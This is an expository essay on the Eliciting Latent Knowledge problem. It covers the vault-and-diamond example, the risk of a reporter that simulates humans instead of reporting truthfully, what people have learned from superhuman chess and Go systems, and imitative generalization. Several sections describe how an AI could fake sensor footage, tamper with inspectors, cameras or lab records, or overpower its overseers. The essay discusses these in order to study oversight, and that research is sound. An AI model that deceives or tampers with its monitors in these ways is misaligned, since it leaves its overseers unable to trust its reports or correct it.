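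Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating. Developers would collect labels from people after one year of assisted research, after two years, and so on, hoping the reporter would learn to give the answers people would reach in the very long run. Suppose they stop after five years, but people would need sixty to discover the transistor effect. A reporter that simulates people after twenty years of research could fit all the labels and still miss the attack. The Alignment Research Center notes that developers could make this harder by marking each label with the years of research behind it, so that the reporter also had to reproduce the mistakes of earlier years. The reporter might then learn how the labels depend on the year, but its answers for a year far outside the data could be meaningless.

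### Checking the outcome instead

All of this may seem irrelevant if somebody can open the vault and look. The vault AI could propose the plans, and an operator who finds the pedestal empty can label a theft without understanding it. Suppose that one inspection takes 0.001 units. The single unit left over in the example would then cover 1,000 inspections, but less than 1% of the explanation.

For ordinary thefts, this objection succeeds. It fails only if the attack can also deceive whoever checks the result.

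Christiano and colleagues reply that an inspector is another sensor, which a sufficiently capable AI could deceive or disable. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which also contains the earlier hash example, examines several ways to make the check more reliable.

Developers could install extra cameras or microphones whose readings the predictor never has to forecast, and show those readings to the person who supplies the labels. But a reporter could learn to predict these readings too, and then answer as a person would after seeing all of them. This needn't take much more computation than simulating a person who sees one camera. The AI might notice the extra sensors, or use what the developers have done before to guess where they are. Having an inspector open the vault has the same problem. A reporter could fit every label by predicting what the inspector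 will find, and it would give a wrong answer as soon as a plan deceived the inspector too.

Developers could also choose the sensors at random and train a model to predict what any sensor would show, including ones nobody has built. People could then look at predictions for hundreds of imaginary cameras. However, every sensor in the training data existed, so the predictions for imaginary ones might be unreliable. If the AI would have found and tampered with any real camera placed where an imaginary one is, the correct prediction might even be the altered picture.

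The owner could also run new experiments afterwards. An assistant might help build an X-ray machine to check whether the diamond on the pedestal is real. The Alignment Research Center replies that an AI could have tampered with the instruments that record the result or the equipment that runs the experiment. In its most extreme example, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with imitations. If someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of the shell cracking and make a yolk in time.

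An experiment could also create the evidence it is supposed to find, because an AI asked to reveal tampering might propose actions that tamper with a working camera. People could guard against this by trusting only short experiments, since revealing old tampering might take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, but they could then miss elaborate tampering. Suppose that tampering that took $10N+100$ steps takes $N$ steps to expose. A simple attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, while an elaborate one of 2,600 steps takes 250. Since a simple attempt from scratch takes only 200 steps, people could not trust a 250-step experiment, and they could judge the room with the most tampering safe.

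These replies show that checking outcomes can fail. The Alignment Research Center explicitly claims no more than that and doesn't estimate how likely the failures are. Stealing a diamond would take an AI far less advanced technology than tiny machines that can imitate an egg, and an AI that could build such machines would pose much larger problems for the owner.

There are also good reasons to think people could make tampering very difficult. The Alignment Research Center observes that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding today without leaving a trace. Overseers can reject a plan whenever the records contain anything strange that could have been avoided, without having to prove that tampering occurred. They can also look for signs that an AI is building other agents to do the tampering. And they would have their own AI systems to help them, so an AI that tried to tamper would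 face other AI systems rather than unaided people.

It gives two reasons for caution. First, if a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a particular dataset, an AI that took control of the computers could rewrite the reading, however good the sensor was. Second, if the most capable systems would tamper whenever they could, safety would depend on the defenders staying physically stronger, and a mistaken assumption or an unexpected shock could remove that advantage.

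Even with better sensors, outcome checks also require someone to carry out a plan before anyone can inspect the result. This is acceptable when the worst result is a stolen diamond in a test vault, but not when a plan would permanently take control away from people, the kind of failure that ultimately concerns Christiano and colleagues. The reporter has to report correctly on such plans before anyone carries them out, after training on plans that were safe to try.

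So the objection holds only where people can safely run a plan and trust the inspection. In those cases they can get labels without an explanation, and the difference in effort between training and explanation doesn't matter. The counterexample still applies to plans that are too dangerous to try or that would defeat the inspection.

### From possible to likely

A harmful plan could rely on exactly the knowledge that people lack without any coincidence, because the vault AI searches through many plans and keeps the one with the best-looking forecast. If people reject every kind of tampering they understand, the tampering that remains among the good-looking plans is the kind they don't understand.

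The Alignment Research Center adds that this gets worse as the task gets harder. Suppose that one plan in a million really protects the diamond and one in a million fakes its safety undetectably. Half of the plans with perfect footage are then fakes. If thieves improve until real protection is a hundred times rarer, while faking stays as easy as before, the share of fakes rises to

$$\frac{1}{1+0.01}\approx 99\%$$

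Stronger sensors would lower this share again by making undetectable fakes rarer. So the premise about harmful plans is quite likely to hold if undetectable tampering is easier than the real task, and much less likely if it isn't.

The final step, from missing labels to a dishonest reporter, is also only a possibility. The labels are consistent with both an assisted human simulator and a direct translator, and the argument doesn't establish which one training would produce.

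A developer who wanted to know the actual risk would have to put a probability on each uncertain step. Someone might, for example, give a 60% chance that important knowledge remains too expensive to explain, a 50% chance that a plan using it could also defeat the inspections, and a 40% chance that training then produces an assisted human simulator. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the overall risk is

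$$0.6\times0.5\times0.4=0.12$$

These numbers are invented, and Christiano and colleagues don't give any for these steps. Any result above zero is enough for their argument against a method that is supposed to work in every possible case. But a developer deciding whether to rely on AI assistance for the next system would need to know whether the result is closer to 12% or to 0.1%.

The answer probably also depends on how capable the system is. Christiano and colleagues describe one optimistic view in which developers use debate and similar methods only on weaker AI systems, and those systems help find a better solution before the methods stop working. The Alignment Research Center thinks such difficulties may remain manageable for a long time even in fairly pessimistic cases, perhaps until AI systems are well beyond human ability.

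## How much of what AI systems discover people have been able to learn

AI systems already play chess and Go better than any human, predict the shapes of proteins and find new mathematical proofs. How much experts have learned from these systems is some evidence of whether explanation really lags so far behind training.

It matters to an operator whether people learned the mechanism behind a discovery, could only check the result, or relied on the AI's answer. Only people who know the mechanism can use it to stage new thefts themselves.

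### Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct attempt to teach people something that only a machine had learned. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in its activations, the numbers its network computes while choosing a move.

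In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ the activations after $t$ moves of a worse one. A concept is then a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that scores the preferred continuation higher at every step:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+} > v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{for } t=1,\dots,T$$

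Such a vector represents something the good plan has more of than the bad one, such as active pieces. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

They then filtered the candidates twice. For the teachability test, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples and checked whether it improved on the others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty test kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could, and it removed a further 27.1% of what remained. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 survived:

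$$1000\times 0.024\times 0.729\approx 17$$

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, studied 13 of the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's play | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
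|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues checked for general learning in the student network by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster did the equivalent.

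One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. A grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. That seemingly harmless pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing.

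A good chess player can follow this once someone points it out, and could probably construct another position that uses it. An operator has to do the same with a camera exploit. But the chess explanation covers only one position. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not capture the full concept, and that it isn't immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The grandmasters received no verbal explanation, and they seem to have gained a partial skill that neither they nor the researchers could fully put into words.

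An operator with this kind of skill could still be useful. If about half of the attempted thefts succeeded, the operator could label each attempt correctly by inspecting the pedestal afterward. When nobody can inspect the outcome, the operator has to know whether the exploit worked, and 47% is far too low for that.

The filtering limits what the results can show about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already proved teachable to another network, so their success on eight of 13 is not an estimate of how much people could learn overall. The filtering also doesn't show that 97.6% of the knowledge is unteachable, because candidates could drop out if they applied to only one position or if earlier versions of AlphaZero had already learned them. The method also finds only concepts that the network stores in a simple linear form. Operators who learned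 from a predictor in this way would learn the most explainable part of its knowledge first, and doing well on that part would not show whether they could learn the rest.

One result goes against the premise that training is the easier way to acquire knowledge, because teaching these concepts took much less computation than discovering them. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student network reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, which probably made it much easier to teach than a person. The comparison also leaves out the work of finding the few concepts worth teaching.

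### What Go players learned from stronger programs

The chess study was short and involved four people, whereas the whole Go profession has been learning from machines since March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move that KataGo, another superhuman program, would have chosen. The quality of human play had changed comparatively little for 66 years. After 2016 and 2017 it improved markedly, and players departed from known sequences earlier in the game.

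Several results suggest that players did more than memorize the programs' moves. The improvement also appears in the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just deviated from the best line. It appears between moves 21 and 50 as well, even though 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before by move 21. The professionals seem to have learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions, as an operator would have to do when staging a new kind of theft.

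*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that the new Go programs caused the improvement in human play after 2016. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The timing suggests that the form of the help matters. According to research summarized in *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of play stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program became available, almost a year after AlphaGo's victory. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) explains that AlphaGo had shown players unorthodox tactics in a handful of games, whereas later programs let them see what the AI would do in many positions. Professionals seem to have learned much less from watching a machine win than from being able to question it. Operators would probably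 also learn more from an assistant that can answer "what if the camera were a different model?" than from a list of successful attacks.

However, the improvement in that research leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. People remain far behind the machines. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives ratings below 3,900 for human players and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games. On the Elo scale introduced earlier, a player rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600:

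$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(5185-3900)/400}}\approx 0.0006$$

Part of this gap exists because the machine can calculate many more continuations, so the gap doesn't measure how much people failed to understand. Still, professionals have had free access to the programs for years, with their careers at stake, and have learned only enough to play somewhat better.

There may also have been less to learn than the shock of AlphaGo's victory suggested. Beheim analyzed over 118,000 games and found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly, which he takes as a sign that people and machines had converged. This fits an account by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favor of its own. Professionals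 now study the new patterns. If a predictor's knowledge overlaps with human knowledge to a similar extent, assistants would only have to explain what people don't already know.

People can adopt a discovery without understanding it, as they did with the most famous move of the 2016 match. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game broke a rule that players learn as children, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Silver says that such a move is now part of Go knowledge, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people still don't understand the general concept behind it. Both can be true, because a player can copy the move in similar positions without knowing why it works. Similarly, an operator who learned an exploit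 without understanding why it works could repeat it on the camera where it first succeeded, but would have little idea which other cameras were vulnerable.

### Strategies that survive after the machine has gone

Go players can keep consulting their programs. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether a machine's discovery persists once the machine is no longer there. Their 1,155 participants earned points by making ten moves through a network of linked nodes. The obvious strategy was to take the best reward available at each step, which yielded at most $10\times200=2{,}000$ points. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early on in order to reach links worth 400 each, for a maximum of

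$$7\times 400-3\times 50=2{,}650$$

People rarely try this because they avoid losses. A small AI system found it within five minutes by practicing on 1,000 networks, while participants in the first generation had time for six.

Brinkmann and colleagues formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the players in the first generation were machines. Later players each chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing that player's average score, and watched how that player solved four networks. They then solved new networks alone. Of the 600 players in the human-only groups, only one discovered the better strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed groups, people used it in every later generation, although the machines had taken part only in the first. The other six groups eventually lost it.

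In each of the 15 mixed groups, at least one person learned the strategy directly after the machines demonstrated it. This is encouraging for the operator strategy, which needs only a few people to understand an exploit. Between 30% and 50% of the human players in later generations of the mixed groups described the machines' strategy in writing. Some of the others may have used it without being able to explain it, and some never learned it.

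The task was designed to make this possible, though. The better strategy can be stated in one short sentence, "accept losses early", and everyone could see from the scores that it worked. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that strategies requiring long, precise sequences of actions were too complex for people to learn and pass on. In computer simulations, good strategies also failed to spread when rewards were so noisy that learners couldn't tell who was doing well. An exploit that corrupts memory through 40 exact steps and leaves perfect footage would have both problems, because people would find the steps hard to learn and would have no visible score to check whether they had got them right.

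### When predictions outrun intuition

Protein structure prediction is the clearest case so far of people using a discovery they haven't learned. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaFold with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and classify what AlphaFold found as unlearnable for people because its predictions haven't yet led to new human intuitions about how proteins fold. Laboratory measurements can still provide labels, but biologists would have to use the model to design a new case that depended on what it has learned about folding.

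The word "yet" leaves open whether this knowledge is beyond people or nobody has extracted it. Schut and colleagues suggest their chess method could serve as a framework for other systems, but they didn't try it on any others. Chess made the work easier in ways that biology wouldn't. The grandmasters could learn directly from example moves, AlphaZero supplied a correct answer to every puzzle, and players have spent centuries developing a shared understanding of the game.

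Researchers disagree about how much of what AI systems discover people will be able to learn. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that when a network has learned to handle new cases well, people can understand the algorithms it uses. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They start from the idea that a network handles new cases by picking up regularities in the world, and that explanations describe regularities. They have not proved the principle, but present it as an assumption that research into the inner workings of networks has to make.

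Hewitt and colleagues are less optimistic about existing vocabulary. They expect superhuman systems to widen the communication gap between people and machines, and they propose coining new words for machine concepts. New words might make explanation easier, since people can build on a named concept without repeating its full description. For example, an operator with one word for a complicated pattern of memory errors could combine that concept with other ideas much more easily.

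Neither position settles the premise about how much computation teaching takes. Even if people could understand every algorithm in a predictor, teaching them might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Hewitt and colleagues themselves point out that new words only help with concepts close enough to what people already know.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should act as teachers, tracking what a student knows and introducing superhuman concepts step by step. This resembles what the assistants would do for an operator, and Go players' experience suggests it could work better than fixed examples. But Kim and colleagues warn that the approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behavior in a deceptive one. It is therefore best suited to assistants that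 people already have reason to trust.

### Proofs that people can read and answers they can check

In mathematics, an AI often has to produce the explanation to produce the result. Scientific American reports that researchers submitted two papers on the same day in 2026 that proved the same result and credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. One author of each paper had heard the open question earlier that month. Because the papers contain proofs, other researchers can check each step and learn why the result holds.

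But people can obtain such a proof without understanding it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) states that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion, and that in some cases the people prompting them had no formal mathematical expertise. Until an expert reads the proof, these people rely on the AI's answer.

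Readable proofs are still evidence against any general claim that people can't keep up with AI discoveries. A long proof can be much easier to follow than to find, and an operator who received an exploit in this form could check each step before using it. But the Alignment Research Center's concern applies even if some discoveries are easy to explain. A proof leaves out whatever the network had learned that led it to try one approach out of thousands, and a mathematician who understands the proof perfectly may be no better at finding the next one. A predictor's knowledge of the vault is more like this unwritten knowledge, because training rewards the predictor for predicting footage accurately and never requires it to give reasons.

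Physics calculations fall between proofs and protein predictions. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and tools for writing and running code, got 98% of the final answers right for an average of under $3 per problem. The grading covered only numerical answers, so a correct answer doesn't show that anyone understood how the model reached it.

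The physicists made the problems much as an operator stages a scenario. Many took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed some parameters. They could then get the new answer by modifying their existing code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and adapt it. One physicist needed about a day for a problem about black holes that he estimated would have taken other experts several days. Like the operator who picks a camera vulnerability, he had an advantage because he had set up the case.

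Still, several of the model's answers that first looked wrong turned out to be correct, and the errors were in the physicists' solutions. Just two wrong answers among 50 would be an error rate of 4%, which is 400 times the 1 in 10,000 that Christiano and colleagues hoped to stay below. Evidently, experts can mislabel a case in their own specialty even when they know how it was constructed.

The same episode shows how AI help can improve labels without teaching anyone a new mechanism. The model's answer showed the physicists where to look, and they could then recheck a calculation whose methods they already understood. An operator could similarly use an assistant to catch a failed exploit that had been recorded as a success. But if the physicists had been unable to redo the calculation, they would have had to choose between their own answer and the model's. Accepting the model's answer because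 it is usually right might produce more accurate labels on average, but the labels would then reflect what the model reported, which the reporter was supposed to let people check.

### When checking becomes the slowest step

Sometimes people can discover that an AI's strangest suggestions are correct only by testing them. Dharna and colleagues mention automated systems that proposed physics experiments researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Such tests can show what happens even when no one yet understands why, and that is often enough for an operator. But AI can produce suggestions much faster than people can test them.

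The assistants at the vault could therefore create a backlog. If they proposed 50 plausible exploits a week and people could test only 20, the backlog would grow by 30 a week while the predictor continued to train. Automated laboratories could speed up testing, but people would then have to trust the laboratories' records, which an AI might be able to alter. Without automated testing, operators would have to choose which exploits to test, and the reporter would get no labels for thefts that used the untested ones, including some that people could easily have understood.

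## Giving overseers the AI's own model of the world

If operators have to understand and test every exploit before they use it, they may never catch up with a predictor that learns by gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a more radical strategy. People would use an optimizer to find the model of the world that best predicts the vault's footage, then reason from that model as if it were their own, rather than improve their understanding one explanation at a time.

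Their speculative method for doing this is imitative generalization. Christiano first called the idea "learning the prior", because it is meant to give a learning system human expectations about what is plausible before it sees any data. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) explains a simplified version with an example about dogs.

### Letting people choose between explanations

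Suppose people have to sort photos of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds. They have one set of photos with correct labels and another set without any. Every husky in the labeled set is standing on snow, while some huskies in the other set are on grass. A neural network could learn that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half. Both rules fit the labeled photos, but people would reject the second immediately, even if they had never seen a husky.

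Imitative generalization searches for written instructions that people find plausible and that lead them to the right labels on the labeled photos. People then use the best instructions to label a random sample of the new photos, and a network trained on their answers labels the rest. The network only imitates people on the same kind of photos it trained on, so the risky step from snow to grass depends on human judgment.

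At the vault, the instructions become a proposed change to people's beliefs about the world, and the labels become the footage that followed each plan. The procedure would go like this:

1. The search proposes a change $m$, such as "reading one memory location very often can alter its neighbors".
2. People with AI assistants judge how plausible $m$ is. They also say what footage they would expect in some recorded cases if $m$ were true.
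3. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgment, because nobody could make them for millions of cases.
4. The search looks for the change with the best score, and people keep supplying new judgments about the changes it is currently considering.

*Notes on learning the prior* derives the score from Bayes' rule. If $D$ is the set of recorded cases, then

$$P(m\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid m)\,P(m)}{P(D)}$$

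The denominator is the same for every $m$, so it doesn't affect which change is most probable. If the cases are independent, taking logarithms gives

$$m^*=\arg\max_m\left[\log P_H(m)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_H\!\left(v_2^{(i)}\mid v_1^{(i)},a^{(i)},m\right)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, and $v_1^{(i)}$, $a^{(i)}$ and $v_2^{(i)}$ are the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage in case $i$. $P_H(m)$ is the probability that assisted people assign to the change $m$ before they consider the cases. Each term in the sum uses the probability they would assign to the recorded footage if they accepted $m$. $m^*$ is the change with the highest total.

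The earlier example of repeated memory access shows how the two parts of the score compete. People who don't understand the effect expect the diamond to look safe after 2% of the plans with this feature, while the predictor expects 50%. Suppose that the records contain 40 such plans and the diamond looked safe after 20 of them. Accepting the change would improve people's predictions by

$$20\log_2\frac{0.50}{0.02}+20\log_2\frac{0.50}{0.98}\approx 73\text{ bits}$$

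If people gave the strange idea a one-in-a-million chance, it would carry a penalty of about 20 bits, which the improvement would easily exceed. With ten plans and five safe-looking diamonds, the improvement would be about 18 bits, slightly less than the penalty, so the idea would be rejected. People's sense of what is plausible therefore protects them from adopting odd theories on thin evidence, but enough footage can outweigh it.

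Nobody has to explain the effect or label a theft for any of this, because the camera has already recorded what the search needs.

### What the operator could do with it

An operator who had adopted $m^*$ could, in principle, stage the transistor attack. In the earlier illustration, people understood 140 of the 200 vulnerabilities that the predictor could recognize. If the search found changes that covered the other 60, operators could stage thefts that exploited those too. An assisted human simulator that knew only the original 140 would then get 60 labels wrong, and training would favor the direct translator.

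The change might be far too large for anyone to read, so operators would consult it through AI assistants. For instance, two assistants could debate what a plan would do if everything in $m^*$ were true, quoting only the relevant parts.

In imitative generalization, people have to make the forecasts themselves using the proposed change, so a change that sounds convincing but doesn't help them predict the footage gets a low score. By contrast, an AI asked for a forecast and an explanation could give an explanation that has nothing to do with how it made the forecast.

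### Writing down what a network knows

The simplest form for $m$ would be a long text, but Barnes points out several problems. People might take impractically long to read it. Searching through possible texts is also hard, because there is no gradient to show how to change the words. The biggest problem is that some knowledge may not fit into words efficiently. A text containing everything a vision network knows about images would be extremely long, and it is even less clear how written instructions could teach someone how proteins fold.

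The alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A blind person who had to label the dogs using only a text would have to calculate edges and shapes from individual pixels. If they had an annotated network, they could run it and learn that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat had responded, without needing to know how those detectors worked.

However, the notes could be wrong. If a note called the snow detector a "husky detector", people couldn't catch the mistake from the labeled photos, because every husky in them is on snow. They would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responded to snow and not to ears, tail or coat, and judge the note implausible. Similarly, a note for the vault might describe part of the network as representing a diamond on the pedestal when it really represents a picture of one.

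Judging whether a whole model is plausible may also be much harder than using it. *Notes on learning the prior* observes that someone labeling a photo of a dog needs only the model's information about similar dogs, whereas the plausibility judgment $P_H(m)$ depends on everything in the model. If a model contained a million claims and one was absurd, a person who read 1,000 of them at random would have a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Assistants could search for suspicious claims, but people would then depend on the assistants to find them.

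For these reasons, Barnes describes imitative generalization as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Christiano and colleagues consider it even more speculative than debate and amplification. They again assume that the technical problems can be solved, because they think an important obstacle would remain even then.

### A better model with no diamond in it

An ontology is the set of things a model treats as making up the world. Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add facts about transistors and leave familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the score depends on how well people predict footage, and it doesn't require the model to keep those variables. If a model without them made better predictions, enough footage could outweigh people's reluctance to adopt it.

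The operator could then predict in great detail what the camera would show, but have no way to use the model to answer a question about the diamond. As before, this problem matters only where people can't safely run the plan and then trust an inspection of the result.

It might be worse if the model kept the old words but changed their meanings. For example, "the diamond is in the room" might come to mean that a diamond appears on camera. An operator who didn't notice would label a theft hidden by perfectly faked footage as safe, and training would penalize the direct translator for reporting the theft.

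Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables in their proofs. They note that without this assumption, even defining the goal may be difficult, because it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if the question refers to something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

The easiest mismatch to imagine is between people who think in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues don't expect this to be the real difficulty, because they think ordinary science might close that gap efficiently. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do. For example, it could use unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread to predict the course of a society, without representing what any individual wants.

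Their main worry is still messy knowledge that people lack words for. In 2021 they could recognize some structures inside large language models but could not recognize many others. They considered it possible that such models mostly use human concepts, and also possible that some of the models' reasoning is quite alien. The mismatch is therefore a plausible danger, but their argument doesn't show that it will occur in capable predictors.

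### Cells and objects in the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, the two ontologies are simple enough to write out in full. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. As before, the predictor models individual cells and people see only block counts, here for blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. From these counts, people have worked out that their world contains confusing "active" regions and several kinds of object:

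| Object | Living cells | Behavior | Chance per step that an active region produces one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still | 5% |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | 3% |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | 1% |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | 2% |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | 0.1% |

The rules for cells involve no chance, so the percentages reflect what people don't know. Over 1,000 steps of activity, people would put the probability of at least one E at about 63%. Someone who knew every cell could work out whether an E would appear. The predictor doesn't know every cell either, but it can rule out arrangements that don't fit the counts so far. If this gives better predictions, imitative generalization will lead people to replace their objects with cells.

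Now someone asks whether there will be an E in a certain area at step 95. Suppose that the new model leaves three possible histories, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All three produce exactly the block counts that people associate with an E. The histories with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 contain the 13-cell pattern, but in the other one, some debris happens to produce the same counts. The right answer is

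$$0.6+0.1=0.7$$

Someone who judged only by the counts would be almost certain that there was an E.

To get 0.7, the operator needs a table that matches each object to its pattern of cells. Christiano and colleagues can include this table in their code because they designed the example. The people in the example have never seen a cell, and nothing in the new model is called E. They could propose a table and check whether it gave sensible answers, but an entry could define E as "any cells whose counts people would take for an E". That entry would in effect be the human simulator again, passing every check based on counts but giving the wrong answer about the debris.

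The correct table can also be more complicated than the human view of the world. A table entry for an object of a million cells must specify every cell, while the description "moves diagonally" is just as short for a large object as for a small one. A preference for simple translations could therefore lead to the wrong one.

### Recognizing the right translation

Christiano and colleagues think the problem may still be solvable. People may be unable to discover the best model through ordinary science, but once they have it, they can examine how it works. They compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us their code, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could watch ourselves walking around in the simulation, and the correct match between the code and everyday things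 might "click into place", perhaps after only a few years.

The Game of Life makes this hope seem reasonable. If people could look at the cells whenever their counts indicated an E, they would usually find the same moving 13-cell pattern, and would probably soon recognize the debris as something different. Developers could use a translation that people recognized in this way to train the reporter.

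Still, Christiano and colleagues want to be able to say how people would recognize the right translation for any model they might be given, not just that people might recognize it. People might not have time to carry out the procedure, but there should be a convincing argument that it would work if they did.

*Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021) explores one possible test. Suppose one camera hack leaves no visible trace and a slightly different one leaves a glitch in the picture. The right translation reports a hacked camera in both cases, but a translation that works backwards from the footage reports a safe diamond in the first case and a hacked camera in the second. Its answer changes completely between two nearly identical situations, so people might reject translations that make such jumps.

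It is hard to decide which situations are almost the same. In human terms, the hacks differ by one glitch, but the test also has to identify the corresponding small change inside the AI's model. Christiano found it very hard to learn such changes without going through the footage, and going through the footage would bring back the bad translation. He also suggests making the translation itself readable to people, perhaps by finding it with imitative generalization, but he doesn't turn either idea into an algorithm.

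Even a correct translation would leave things out. If the AI models bacteria and people don't, it might translate an infection as "Alice is sick" and omit the cause. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, because tiny machines that people have no concept of could be controlling events. He came to think it was probably manageable, since events people can't understand are dangerous only if they have consequences people do understand. For example, the machines might influence many apparently random events in people's brains so that those people eventually choose to make more paperclips. People could notice that the events all push in the same direction, even if they didn't understand how the machines worked.

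That argument doesn't help if the translation is wrong. Christiano and colleagues say the original problem then returns, because people have a model that forecasts footage very well but no reliable way to get answers about the diamond from it. If they train a reporter to translate the model using cases they can already label, they may get a human simulator again. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding the right translation "ontology identification", and in 2021 they couldn't tell whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

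### Requiring the AI to use human concepts

Developers could instead try to prevent the mismatch by rewarding the predictor for using human concepts. For example, they could inspect the network and give it a higher score if they found parts that stood for diamonds, robbers and sensors. The assistants could then explain the predictor's model of the world in familiar terms.

Training might produce parts that represent familiar concepts but don't affect the network's forecasts. For example, some neurons could respond perfectly to diamonds while the network used other neurons to make its forecasts. The score would have to reward familiar concepts only when the forecasts depended on them. Checking that dependence would require most of the understanding of networks that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

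The other problem is that a predictor restricted to human concepts may take more computation to train or forecast less well. Suppose that training an unrestricted predictor takes 100 units of computation and training a reporter takes 10. Doubling the computation for the reporter would raise the total from 110 to 120, which a developer might accept. But if the restriction doubled the computation for the predictor, the total would rise to 210, and a competitor could avoid the increase by leaving out the restriction.

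A milder version would use gradient descent only to learn about narrow subjects that people don't understand, such as how transistors fail, and would keep the human model of everything else, so the operator would still have a variable for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility but don't pursue it. The approach would require working out how the narrow models fit together and how narrow they have to be, and in the worst case they consider, broad, incomprehensible models are extremely useful.

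How strong this reply is for a particular system depends on how much more a predictor costs when it has to use human concepts. A developer could pay an extra 2%, but if the extra cost were 100%, developers would probably need to agree not to train unrestricted predictors.

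## Why more labeled scenarios may not produce an honest reporter

Assistance, a model found by search, and a predictor limited to human concepts are all ways to get more correct labels. In the example with 200 camera vulnerabilities, assistance let operators stage and label 140 kinds of theft instead of 100. But nobody can label the other 60. Separately, several different reporters fit the 140 labels perfectly, so something other than the labels determines which one training produces.

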